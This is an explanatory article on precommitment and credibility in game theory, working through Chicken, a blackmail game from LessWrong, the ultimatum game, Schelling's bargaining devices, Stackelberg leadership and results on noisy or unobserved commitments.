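# Precommitment and acausal reasoning in adversarial games: why the first to commit does not always win

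## Games, threats and commitments: the terms needed

Precommitment is an act or disposition that fixes in advance what a player will do, even if doing it later goes against the player's own interest. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The economist Thomas Schelling made it central to the study of bargaining and nuclear deterrence around 1960. A player who visibly gives up an option can sometimes get more than a player who keeps every option open. This works only if the opponent reasons about the lost option in a particular way, so the subject also involves decision theory, the study of how a single agent ought to choose.

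The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window. She can no longer swerve, and the other driver, seeing this, swerves. But he might have thrown out his own wheel a moment earlier, in which case neither can prevent the crash. Or he might not see her throw out the wheel, and he may well keep going straight in the hope that she will swerve.

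### Three games

We can use numbers to say exactly what each driver should do. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. A payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. In this table, driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
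| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B goes straight, A gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so A should swerve. If B swerves, A should go straight, which gives A 1 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In Chicken's two obvious equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better by going straight instead.

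The game also has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. If B goes straight with probability p, A's average payoff is −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p from going straight. The two are equal at p = 1/10. If each driver goes straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, both expect −0.1, and they crash in one game in a hundred on average. Nothing in the table favours A over B, so a driver can gain a lot by throwing the steering wheel onto the road.

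The second game is a version of blackmail from Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong that follows a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. The Baron threatens to reveal the affair unless she pays him, though the scandal would ruin him as much as her. She decides whether to pay, and he sees her choice before deciding whether to reveal the affair. The Baron's payoff is listed first.

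| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

Payment moves 10 from her to him, and exposure costs each of them 100.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, both get nothing. For simplicity, we assume that offers come in whole dollars and that each player cares only about its own money.

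### Backward induction and credibility

Where players move in turn, one can solve the game from its end. This is backward induction: work out what the last player would do in its own interest at each point it might reach, take that as settled, and go back to the choice before. A responder with an offer of $1 in front of her can have $1 or nothing, so she accepts. The proposer foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of $0 leaves her indifferent, and the method doesn't settle what she does with it.)

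The same analysis undermines the Baron's threat to talk. If the Countess has paid, silence gives him 10 and talking gives him −90. If she has refused, silence gives him 0 and talking gives him −100, so he keeps quiet either way. She can work this out too, so she keeps her money and the game ends at (0, 0). His threat lacks credibility, meaning that she has no reason to expect him to carry it out.

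Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose a responder plans to refuse anything under $5 and a proposer offers $5. Each plan is a best response to the other. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, and the responder, who receives $5, never has to refuse anything. But this equilibrium depends on a refusal that she would not go through with if offered $4. A Countess who pays and a Baron who would talk only if she refused are in equilibrium for the same reason. Backward induction eliminates both pairs of plans because it requires players to make the best choice at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

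Some announced responses are credible on their own. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) describes a stylised Cuban Missile Crisis in which the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. The Soviets stay away because they know that the Americans would rather fight than back down if they ran it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes warnings from threats in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If someone says "I shall do X unless you do Y", Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. With the preferences Slantchev assigns, the Americans are giving a warning. The Baron is making a threat, and so is a responder who announces that she will turn down $4. Usage varies, and Slantchev himself calls any pledge to impose costs on a defiant opponent a threat.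 Parfit's narrower sense is the one that matters for precommitment, because self-interest is enough for a speaker to carry out a warning, but carrying out a threat requires something more.

### What counts as a precommitment

How people can bind themselves to a threat is less obvious than the steering wheel example suggests. The LessWrong thread *How can humans make precommitments?* opens with the problem that a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. By then, carrying it out brings only loss, so a rational future self will drop it, which means the person was never committed.

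Several replies propose changing the payoffs the future self will face. A car buyer can sign a contract that makes her pay a large fee unless she gets the price below a certain figure. A company can send a negotiator who earns nothing unless he gets the price he was sent for. *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, says that in the game-theoretic view a player has precommitted when the penalty for backing out outweighs the gain. In the Baron's case the penalty has to exceed 100. Suppose he leaves a bond worth 150 with a notary, who will keep it if the Countess refuses and he stays silent. After a refusal he now gets −100 by talking and −150 by keeping quiet. He would therefore talk, so the bond has in effect turned his threat into a warning, and backward induction leads the Countess to pay.

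A precommitment can also be a disposition of the player, with no outside party to enforce it. Parfit imagines a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him, and a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats whatever the cost. In his example, a threat-fulfiller on a desert island uses a bomb to force the only other person there to work for him. The other man ends this slavery by turning himself into a threat-ignorer, since there is nothing to gain by threatening such a person. Then the man with the bomb has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, the threat-fulfiller carries out his threat, and both die. Both men were committed, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have each thrown their steering wheel out of the window. Parfit thinks it was rational for the threat-ignorer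 to acquire his disposition but irrational to act on it by refusing to hand over the coconut.

Intentions and promises are easily mistaken for precommitments. An intention is a plan that the player remains free to drop. The Baron may sincerely intend to talk if she refuses, but change his mind once she does. A promise, in Slantchev's usage, is a pledge to reward the other side for complying. The player who makes a promise has to give something up when it works, whereas the player who makes a threat has to do so when it fails. The Baron's demand contains both a threat to talk and a promise of silence. Only the threat needs a bond, because he already has an interest in keeping the promise, with a payoff of 10 for silence and −90 for talking.

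A bluff is a false appearance of being committed, as when a driver throws a spare steering wheel out of the window. Parfit points out that a self-interested person may do best by appearing trustworthy without being so. He sets this possibility aside by assuming that everyone is transparent, meaning unable to lie convincingly.

A signal is whatever informs the other player, and a commitment can exist without one. Slantchev's example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which responds automatically to any atomic explosion on Soviet territory by contaminating the whole atmosphere. The device is a very firm commitment, but it deters nobody because the Soviets have not told the Americans about it. Slantchev therefore wants the limit on one's choices to be observable as well as irreversible. Throwing away the steering wheel is both, which is probably why people confuse commitments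 with signals.

The wheel example is also slightly misleading. One contributor to *How can humans make precommitments?* objected that ripping off the wheel makes only an unconditional commitment, while most coercion requires a conditional one, such as "if you do this, I will do that". The Baron's situation shows why, because he has four possible rules for responding to the Countess, which *The Blackmail Equation* names.

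| The Baron's rule | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best response | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | stay silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | stay silent | stay silent | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | stay silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

If he committed to revealing the secret whatever she did, as a driver commits to going straight, the Countess would have no reason to pay, because paying wouldn't keep him silent. He can profit only from the conditional rule of revealing it unless she pays.

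LessWrong's wiki entry distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. Formal precommitment consists of steps that others can see, such as making a public statement, putting down a deposit or, for a computer program, rewriting its own code. Effective precommitment requires no such step. If the universe is deterministic, an agent's future actions are already determined, and an observer who knew the agent and its surroundings in enough detail could predict them. People can seldom predict one another that well, so they rely on contracts and witnesses. Effective precommitment matters more where predictors are very good and some agents reason acausally. Such agents consider what depends on their decision without being caused by it, such as another player's prediction of them.

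### Three ways to move first

The common summary "whoever commits first wins" is ambiguous. "First" can mean the first player to act, the first to become bound, or the first whom the other player sees to be bound, and these are often not the same player.

| Situation | Acts first | Bound first | Seen to be bound first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Baron shows the Countess his bond before she decides | Countess | Baron | Baron |
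| A responder shows the proposer that she cannot accept less than $5 | proposer | responder | responder |
| Driver A secretly disables her steering, then driver B throws out his wheel in plain view | neither | A | B |

According to *The Blackmail Equation*, the Baron must decide after the Countess so that he can react to her choice and she cannot react to his. If he revealed the affair before she chose, he would have nothing left to threaten her with. But he must already be bound to his rule when she chooses, and she must find that plausible. Driver A in the bottom row was bound before B but still gets −10, because B had no way of knowing.

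Commenters on Armstrong's post often meant different things by "first". One argued that whoever precommits first wins, because a later commitment can't change what the other side will do. Another replied that there is no "first" in precommitting, because an agent's source code already settles what it will do, and at any particular moment the agent can only signal that fact. The reply is right that effective precommitment has no date, but it doesn't address when the other player finds out. A third commenter took the claim to be about that timing, so that the first party wins if it can make the other learn of its commitment before the other has made one.

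The same readers wondered what stops the Countess from having precommitted never to respond to blackmail. She can do this if she commits in time and the Baron knows about it. Against a Countess who is certain to refuse, the blackmail rule gives him a payoff of −100 and silence gives him 0, so he never makes the demand. One reader inferred that, if all precommitments are public, a Baron who is bound to his threat and makes it must be facing a Countess who had not committed to refuse.

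## Why the first visible commitment wins when players reason causally

Driver A, who disabled her steering in secret, was bound before driver B and still crashed, because B didn't know. A commitment helps only through its effect on the other player's choice. The usual argument that the first visible commitment wins concerns a leader, who commits, and a follower, who chooses after seeing the commitment. It has four premises:

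1. The leader cannot undo the commitment.
2. The follower observes it while still free to choose.
3. The follower believes it.
4. The follower takes it as a fixed fact and chooses the best response to it.

If all four hold, the follower will play its best response to the leader's commitment. The leader can predict the response to each possible commitment and pick the commitment that leads to the best outcome for itself.

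The assumption that the follower takes the commitment as fixed comes from causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects and treat anything the act cannot affect as given. When B sees A's steering wheel lying on the road, nothing he does can put it back, so he compares only two payoffs, −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight.

The argument needs all of its premises. If B knows that A has a second wheel under her seat, he can go straight and leave her to choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10). If he threw out his own wheel before looking up, he sees hers too late to swerve. If he thinks she threw out a spare, he expects her to swerve and goes straight. He may also see the wheel, believe it was the real one and go straight anyway. Parfit's threat-ignorer would do that, and so might a driver who thinks that A's decision to throw out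 her wheel depended on how he would react.

### Chicken and the ultimatum game

In Chicken, A's commitment to go straight gives her a payoff of 1, the highest in the table. Without the commitment she gets 1, −0.1 or −1, depending on which equilibrium the drivers play.

Slantchev works through a similar game in which each side loses 5 instead of 10 in a collision, and one player may first burn the bridge behind him so that he cannot back down. If he leaves the bridge standing and both sides choose at random, each escalates one time in five and his expected payoff is −0.2. If he burns it, the opponent backs down and he gets 1. He does equally well without burning it only if both sides already expect the opponent to back down, so burning it never leaves him worse off.

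The proposer in the ultimatum game keeps $9 because the rules commit him to his offer. But suppose that before he makes it, the responder gives a lawyer irrevocable orders to refuse anything below $9, and shows the proposer a copy. He now gets nothing by offering less than $9, $1 by offering $9, and nothing by offering the full $10, so he offers $9. Either player can get $9 by being the first to make a binding commitment that the other sees. If the responder's orders take effect only after the proposer has made a final offer of $1, the lawyer refuses it and both players get nothing.

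The leader also has to leave the follower something. If the responder's lawyer insisted on all $10, the proposer would get nothing whether or not he agreed, so he would have no self-interested reason to agree.

### The Baron's four rules

The Baron acts after the Countess, so he commits to a rule for responding to her. His problem seems circular because what he should do depends on what she expects of him, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her. *The Blackmail Equation* avoids this by having him evaluate each rule on the supposition that she knows he has adopted it, so he only needs to work out her best response to each rule.

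| The Baron's rule | Her payoff if she pays | Her payoff if she refuses | What she does | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | −110 | 0 | refuses | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | −110 | −100 | refuses | −100 |
| Not-a-word | −10 | 0 | refuses | 0 |
| Blackmail | −10 | −100 | pays | 10 |

She loses nothing by refusing under anti-blackmail and not-a-word. Under blabbermouth the scandal comes either way, so refusing saves her the 10. The blackmail rule is the only one under which she loses more by refusing than by paying, and the difference is 90. Since no other rule gives him more than 0, he adopts this one. He could have asked for 99, because she would still lose less by paying than by refusing.

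His own loss from a scandal doesn't affect this result, because he would suffer it only if he carried out the threat, and she is certain to pay. In *The Blackmail Equation*, he also threatens to burn his palace and boil himself in tar, and his payoff remains 10 as long as he can still commit to all of it.

But the blackmail rule benefits him only if she is very likely to pay. If she pays with probability q, he gets 10q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is above 0 only if q is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. If he would lose 1,000 from a scandal, she would have to be more than 99% certain to pay. A larger loss also makes the commitment harder to arrange, because the bond he leaves with the notary has to exceed it.

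The model also requires that the Countess treat the Baron's rule as a fact she cannot influence, and that he know this about her. In a version with two computer programs, the Baron's program examines the Countess's source code and tries out the four rules only if her program would treat his behaviour as fixed. Her program works out which rule he has adopted, treats it as fixed and picks the better option for her. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and the two players cannot both hold it over each other.

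### How players bind themselves

The classic account of commitment is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice.

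Schelling starts with a bargain in which both sides would accept any price within a range rather than lose the deal. Each knows that the other would give way if it had to, so reasoning about their interests doesn't settle on a price. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,000 still leaves him $4,000 better off, but at any higher price he would lose more on the bet than he gained on the house, so he would rather walk away. He shows the seller the contract, and she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

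Schelling points out that the seller can go to the third party and threaten to sell for $16,000. The third party would then win nothing from the bet, so he should accept a modest sum from her to release the buyer. The Baron's bond has the same weakness. Once the Countess has refused, the Baron is about to talk and the notary can expect nothing from him. The notary should therefore take a small fee to cancel the bond, and the Baron would then stay silent. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, so that buying them all out costs too much.

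Delegation avoids some of this trouble. A buyer can act for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A government can negotiate under a law when its legislature will not return in time to change it. The agent can also have its own incentives. An insurance company threatens to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Schelling suspects that union officials sometimes weaken themselves on purpose by persuading their members that the employer can afford $2. The officials would then lose control of the union, or their own posts, if they settled for the $1.60 on offer.

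Reputation can also make a commitment binding, without a contract. A negotiator who announces a minimum in public makes any later concession embarrassing, and perhaps too damaging to consider. This works only if the public knows both the original demand and the final settlement, so an opponent can defeat the tactic by insisting on secrecy. The tactic also favours the side with more negotiations ahead of it. A union that deals with many employers can argue that a concession to one would hurt it with the others, but an employer with one plant and one union cannot make that argument.

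The military version is to burn one's bridges. Slantchev's example is Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. A player should cut off only its own side's retreat, because a follower who has no way to retreat cannot choose retreat as a best response. In the *Iliad* the Trojans keep trying to burn the Greek ships, which, as Slantchev remarks, would have forced the Greeks to stay and fight.

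Schelling compares all these devices to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still prevent an accident after the other party no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises it. The target of a threat can also defend himself by giving up his ability to yield. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give way, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him.

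Most of these methods are uncertain, and Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, argue that smart contracts come close to providing one. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Once deployed, it runs automatically and its creator can no longer control it. On most blockchains, anyone can read it. One escrow scheme they analyse is meant to hold a buyer's payment safely until a sale is complete, but they show that a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and so lose a deposit.

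### Committing to an act or to a rule

Economists call a game with a leader and a follower a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. According to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), he used the model to argue that a firm with one rival gains if it can commit to how much it will produce.

Suppose the leader can commit to any act x, and write b(x) for the follower's best response to it. Committing to x gives the leader the payoff u(x, b(x)), and the leader's value is the highest payoff it can get in this way. In Chicken, going straight makes the other driver swerve and yields 1, while swerving lets the other go straight and yields −1, so the leader's value is 1. (If the follower has several equally good responses, one also has to say which it will choose.)

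In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule r, which assigns one of the leader's acts to every choice y the follower might make. The follower then chooses the y for which the pair r(y), y gives the follower the highest payoff. Committing to a rule is never worse for the leader than committing to an act, because a rule can prescribe the same act whatever the follower does. The Baron gets 0 if he commits to silence and −100 if he commits to exposure, so the most he can get by committing to an act is 0. With a rule he can get 10. In Chicken, rules don't help the leader, because committing to go straight already secures the best payoff in the table.

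To induce the outcome it wants, a leader can commit to answering every other choice by the follower with the response that hurts the follower most. The follower complies if the leader's chosen outcome is better for it than the best of those alternatives. For the Countess, this means comparing −10 with −100. The leader's own losses from the punishments don't enter the comparison, which is why the Baron's losses don't affect the result. Landis and Schwartzbach use this kind of test to calculate every outcome a leader can induce in a two-player game where the players take turns. In their smallest example, one player can keep a coin or give it away, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, she keeps the coin because he wouldn't carry out the threat. If he has committed to annihilation unless he gets the coin, she gives it to him.

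(They call that outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. The terms overlap when players move in turn, because a complete strategy for the player who moves last is already a rule of response.)

Schelling had made the same distinction with diagrams in 1956. In an ordinary bargain, whoever first commits to an act wins. In his example of deterrence, committing to an act only lets the deterring player move first, which doesn't help him there, so he has to commit to a response that depends on the other player's choice. In another of Schelling's games, the leader must threaten to punish defiance, even though doing so hurts him too, and also promise to pass up a gain if the other player complies. He must bind himself to both, because without the promise the other player would do better to defy him and be punished than to comply and be exploited.

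A rule can also respond to the other player's commitment. Every new British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who is sure to learn what the letters say and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister is now the follower, and ordering retaliation would cause the attack it was meant to deter. In *The Blackmail Equation* the Countess has a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who could protect her in a similar way. He commits to shooting the Baron if the Baron adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth rule, and to leaving him alone otherwise. If the Baron takes this as fixed, his best remaining rules give him 0 and the Countess keeps her money. If the Baron instead makes his own rule depend on the Archduke's,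 the two could keep responding to each other forever.

### When going second is better

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. A wins 1 from B if the sides match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Suppose A commits to heads, irrevocably and in full view, and B believes it and takes it as fixed. B shows tails and A loses 1. A would also lose by committing to tails. All four premises hold, but they guarantee only that B will choose his best response, which in this game is always the worst outcome for A.

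Chicken is different because the drivers have a common interest in avoiding the crash, and the leader exploits that interest. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions a scholar who learnt from the book that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so neither player can threaten an outcome that is bad for both. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, for instance by running its program, and so learn what it will do. This puts the simulated player in the position of a leader. They prove that in zero-sum games only the simulator can benefit.

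They also give a game with the opposite result. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: up | Follower: down |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: left** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Leader: right** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader does better with left whatever the follower does. The follower expects left and plays down, so the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. But if the leader commits to right where the follower can see it, the follower's best response is up, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. The leader doubles its payoff by committing to an act it would never choose in the simultaneous game. The follower would be better off if it could not observe the commitment.

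A leader can do even better by committing to a random choice. Suppose it builds a machine that plays left with probability q and right otherwise, and the follower can inspect the machine but can't see the result before choosing. Up gives the follower 1 − q on average and down gives it 2q, so it plays up as long as q is below 1/3. The leader's average payoff is then 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. With q just under 1/3, this is nearly 2⅓, compared with 2 for committing to always play right.

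Random commitments, which game theorists call mixed strategies, also remove the disadvantage of leading in matching pennies. If A commits to showing heads with probability p, B picks whichever side is less likely to match, and A loses 2p − 1 on average if p is at least a half. A can reduce this average loss to 0 by tossing a fair coin, the same as in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied two-player games in which the leader may commit to any mixed strategy. Except in special cases involving ties, the leader's payoff is unique and at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an act to each player and neither can gain by disobeying.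 With ties, the leader may have a range of possible payoffs, and the theorem compares this whole range with the range of equilibrium payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the analysis to a wider class of games.

The leader can always commit to the strategy it would use in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is then one of its best responses. If other responses are equally good for the follower, the leader can usually break the tie in its own favor by changing the probabilities slightly. In Chicken, a leader who goes straight one time in ten leaves the other driver indifferent between swerving and going straight. If the leader goes straight slightly more often, the other driver swerves, and the leader's average payoff rises from −0.1 to about 0.1. Going straight every time raises it to 1.

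Commitment can therefore help a leader in two ways. In Chicken it selects the leader's favourite of the game's existing equilibria, while in the game of left and right it produces an outcome that was not an equilibrium before. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps to separate the two by proving that, special cases aside, if the leader's best possible commitment is a definite act, then that act and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

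The guarantee that leading does no harm depends on the leader being able to commit to any mixed strategy. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that some leaders who can only commit to staying within certain sets of actions do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Similarly, a player in matching pennies who can commit to heads or tails but not to a coin toss does worse by leading.

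Even where leading benefits a player, the theorem doesn't determine who leads. Von Stengel notes, in the summary of a lecture on a simple economic model, that the players either both want to move first or both want to move second, which makes it hard to explain how they would settle the order themselves. In Chicken, for example, both drivers want to be the one who throws out the steering wheel.

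## Commitments that are unseen, uncertain or simultaneous

Each driver in Chicken wants to be the one who throws out the steering wheel, but neither has to watch the other do it. Suppose driver B puts on a blindfold where A can see him. A now gains nothing by throwing out her wheel, because B can't see it and respond. They are playing the game without commitments, which has an equilibrium where both choose at random and each goes straight one time in ten. Against a driver who does this, A gets −0.1 on average whether she swerves or throws out her wheel. B also expects −0.1 in this equilibrium, which is much better than the −1 he would get if he saw her commit and swerved.

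### Refusing to look

A blindfold is itself a commitment. Unlike a driver who has thrown out his steering wheel, a blindfolded driver can still turn either way, but he can't respond to what the other driver does, so he must act on whatever he expected at the start. As with any commitment, the other driver has to know about the blindfold for it to work. If A doesn't notice B's blindfold and throws out her wheel, B swerves nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, for an average payoff of −1.9.

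People do the same thing when they make themselves hard to reach. Schelling observed that a firm can hand its unpaid bills to a collection agency, which sends demands to the debtors while the firm never hears their pleas or threats. In a well-known story, two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that transmits but can't receive. He announces which hill he is sitting on, and the other has to do all the walking because he can't propose a different place. The parachutist with the radio therefore has a motive to break the receiver himself.

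The Countess could likewise return all the Baron's letters unopened. If he knows this, he expects no payment and would lose 100 by adopting his blackmail rule, so he has no reason to adopt it. If he has already left his bond with the notary, he will talk when no money arrives, and both lose 100.

Ignorance can be harmful, because information about the other player can also prevent a crash. In an online debate about commitment races, one participant therefore proposed an improved blindfold, with a laser scanner that beeps if the other driver swerves but doesn't detect whether she still has a steering wheel. If both drivers use this equipment, he argued, they are playing ordinary Chicken again and neither gains by removing the wheel. His opponent answered that a driver with the scanner loses to one with a plain blindfold. The driver with the scanner will swerve if there is no beep, so the other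 driver should go straight. The first participant replied that going without the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it.

Suppose each driver sees the other's equipment before the start, and drivers with the same equipment play the equilibrium in which both choose at random. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

| | B: blindfold only | B: blindfold and scanner |
|---|---|---|
| **A: blindfold only** | −0.1, −0.1 | 1, −1 |
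| **A: blindfold and scanner** | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

The plain blindfold is better here, whatever the other driver wears. But suppose B hides his scanner, and A goes straight one time in ten because she thinks he can't react. He goes straight whenever she swerves and swerves whenever she doesn't, so he gets 0.8 on average. The scanner therefore helps him if it is secret but harms him if she knows about it. Both drivers lose if each wears a plain blindfold, wrongly believes that the other has a scanner, and goes straight.

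*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) makes the same point about two firms that choose how much to produce. The follower earns less when it can see the leader's output than when it can't. The paper attributes this loss to the leader knowing that the follower can see its output, rather than to the follower's knowledge itself.

### A small chance of being misread

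The blindfolded driver cannot see the leader's commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a follower who sees the leader's act but might see it wrongly. He concluded that even a slight chance of error eliminates the leader's advantage. In his example, each player chooses between S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Cournot, another economist who studied competition between two firms). The leader's payoff is listed first.

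| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is C, so each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, its best response is to copy that move. The leader would then get 5 by playing S but only 4 by playing C, so it plays S.

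Now suppose that the follower receives a signal, "s" or "c", which is right 99 times in 100. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader definitely plays S. In equilibrium, the follower expects what the leader actually does, so a follower that is certain of S treats the signal "c" as one of the rare mistakes and plays S whatever the signal. But the leader can then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. If the leader definitely plays C, the follower likewise ignores any "s" and plays C. The leader would get only 3 by switching to S, so this is an equilibrium, and it's the only one in which neither player chooses at random. The same reasoning works if the signal is wrong once in a million times.

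The argument is surprising because nearly perfect observation gives the same result as no observation. This happens because the follower is completely sure of the leader's act before looking, so no signal that could be mistaken will change its mind.

### What random choices restore

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that his game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, which stays close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed that the example has three equilibria when the signal is 99% accurate. The payoffs in the last column follow from the probabilities.

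| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after "s" | Follower plays S after "c" | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | never | never | never | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε, where ε is the probability that the signal is wrong. The follower gains 1 by matching the leader's act, whichever it is, so it plays the act it thinks more likely. A "c" signal can arise because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or because the leader played C and the signal was right. Each case has probability ε(1 − ε), so after a "c" the follower is indifferent and willing to choose at random.

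The follower's random choice also has to make the leader indifferent between S and C. If the follower always believed the signal, the leader would get 5 − 2ε from S and 4 + 2ε from C, and with little noise it would always play S. The follower would then stop believing a "c". If the follower never believed a "c", the leader would always play C. The leader is indifferent when the follower plays S after a "c" with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). The leader's average payoff is then 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is still 4.875 when one signal in ten is wrong. Turocy's calculations show that a high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. At that limit the leader would get 4.5 if the follower trusted the signal.

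So the leader's advantage can survive noise, but the equilibrium in which it disappears has not yet been ruled out. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the high-commitment one. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of their analysis to games with several leaders and followers. It shows that, except in special cases, a game with small noise has an equilibrium close to at least one outcome that backward induction would give without noise.

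One can also question the follower's certainty. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, imagines a worker whose output equals his effort 9,999 times in 10,000 and is otherwise one unit lower. His employer expects a certain effort but sees output one unit below it. In the standard equilibrium, the employer must believe that the worker made the expected effort and that the rare shortfall occurred. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the worker made less effort. Kim shows that the leader's advantage returns if followers can doubt their expectations after a very unlikely signal.

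In Bagwell's example, a little doubt about the leader's act can be enough to restore the value of commitment. Suppose that a leader who means to play one act slips and plays the other 2% of the time, while the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower expects S and receives a "c", a slip is about twice as likely as a false signal, so the follower plays C. The leader therefore has good reason to aim for S. The outcome without commitment is also no longer an equilibrium. A follower who expects C and receives an "s" now thinks the leader more likely played S, so it responds with S, which makes S the better act for the leader. Bagwell's result holds in this example only if the follower trusts its prediction of the leader more than the signal.

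### Seeing nothing, or paying to see

The risk that the follower sees nothing also affects the leader differently from the risk that it sees a false signal. Suppose the follower sees the leader's act perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and only the follower knows which has happened. If everyone expects S, a follower who sees nothing plays S. The leader gets 5 by playing S. If it switches to C, it gets 4 if seen and 6 if not, or 6 − 2p on average, so it stays with S whenever p is at least a half. A leader who goes unseen four times in ten therefore still gets 5, without either player choosing at random, whereas in Bagwell's version a 1% chance of a false signal removes this equilibrium. A follower who sees nothing knows this and can act on its expectation, but a follower with a false signal can't tell it from a true one. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer study this kind of uncertainty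 in a game with different payoffs, where the leader needs to be seen at least three times in four.

In other cases, the follower must pay to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a result by Vardy (2004) that the leader then loses its whole advantage in every equilibrium without random choices, however low the price. If the follower is sure that the leader will play S, it has no reason to pay to see the move, and if it doesn't look, the leader does better by playing C. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds a similar loss in many standard economic games, but commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than fully rational.

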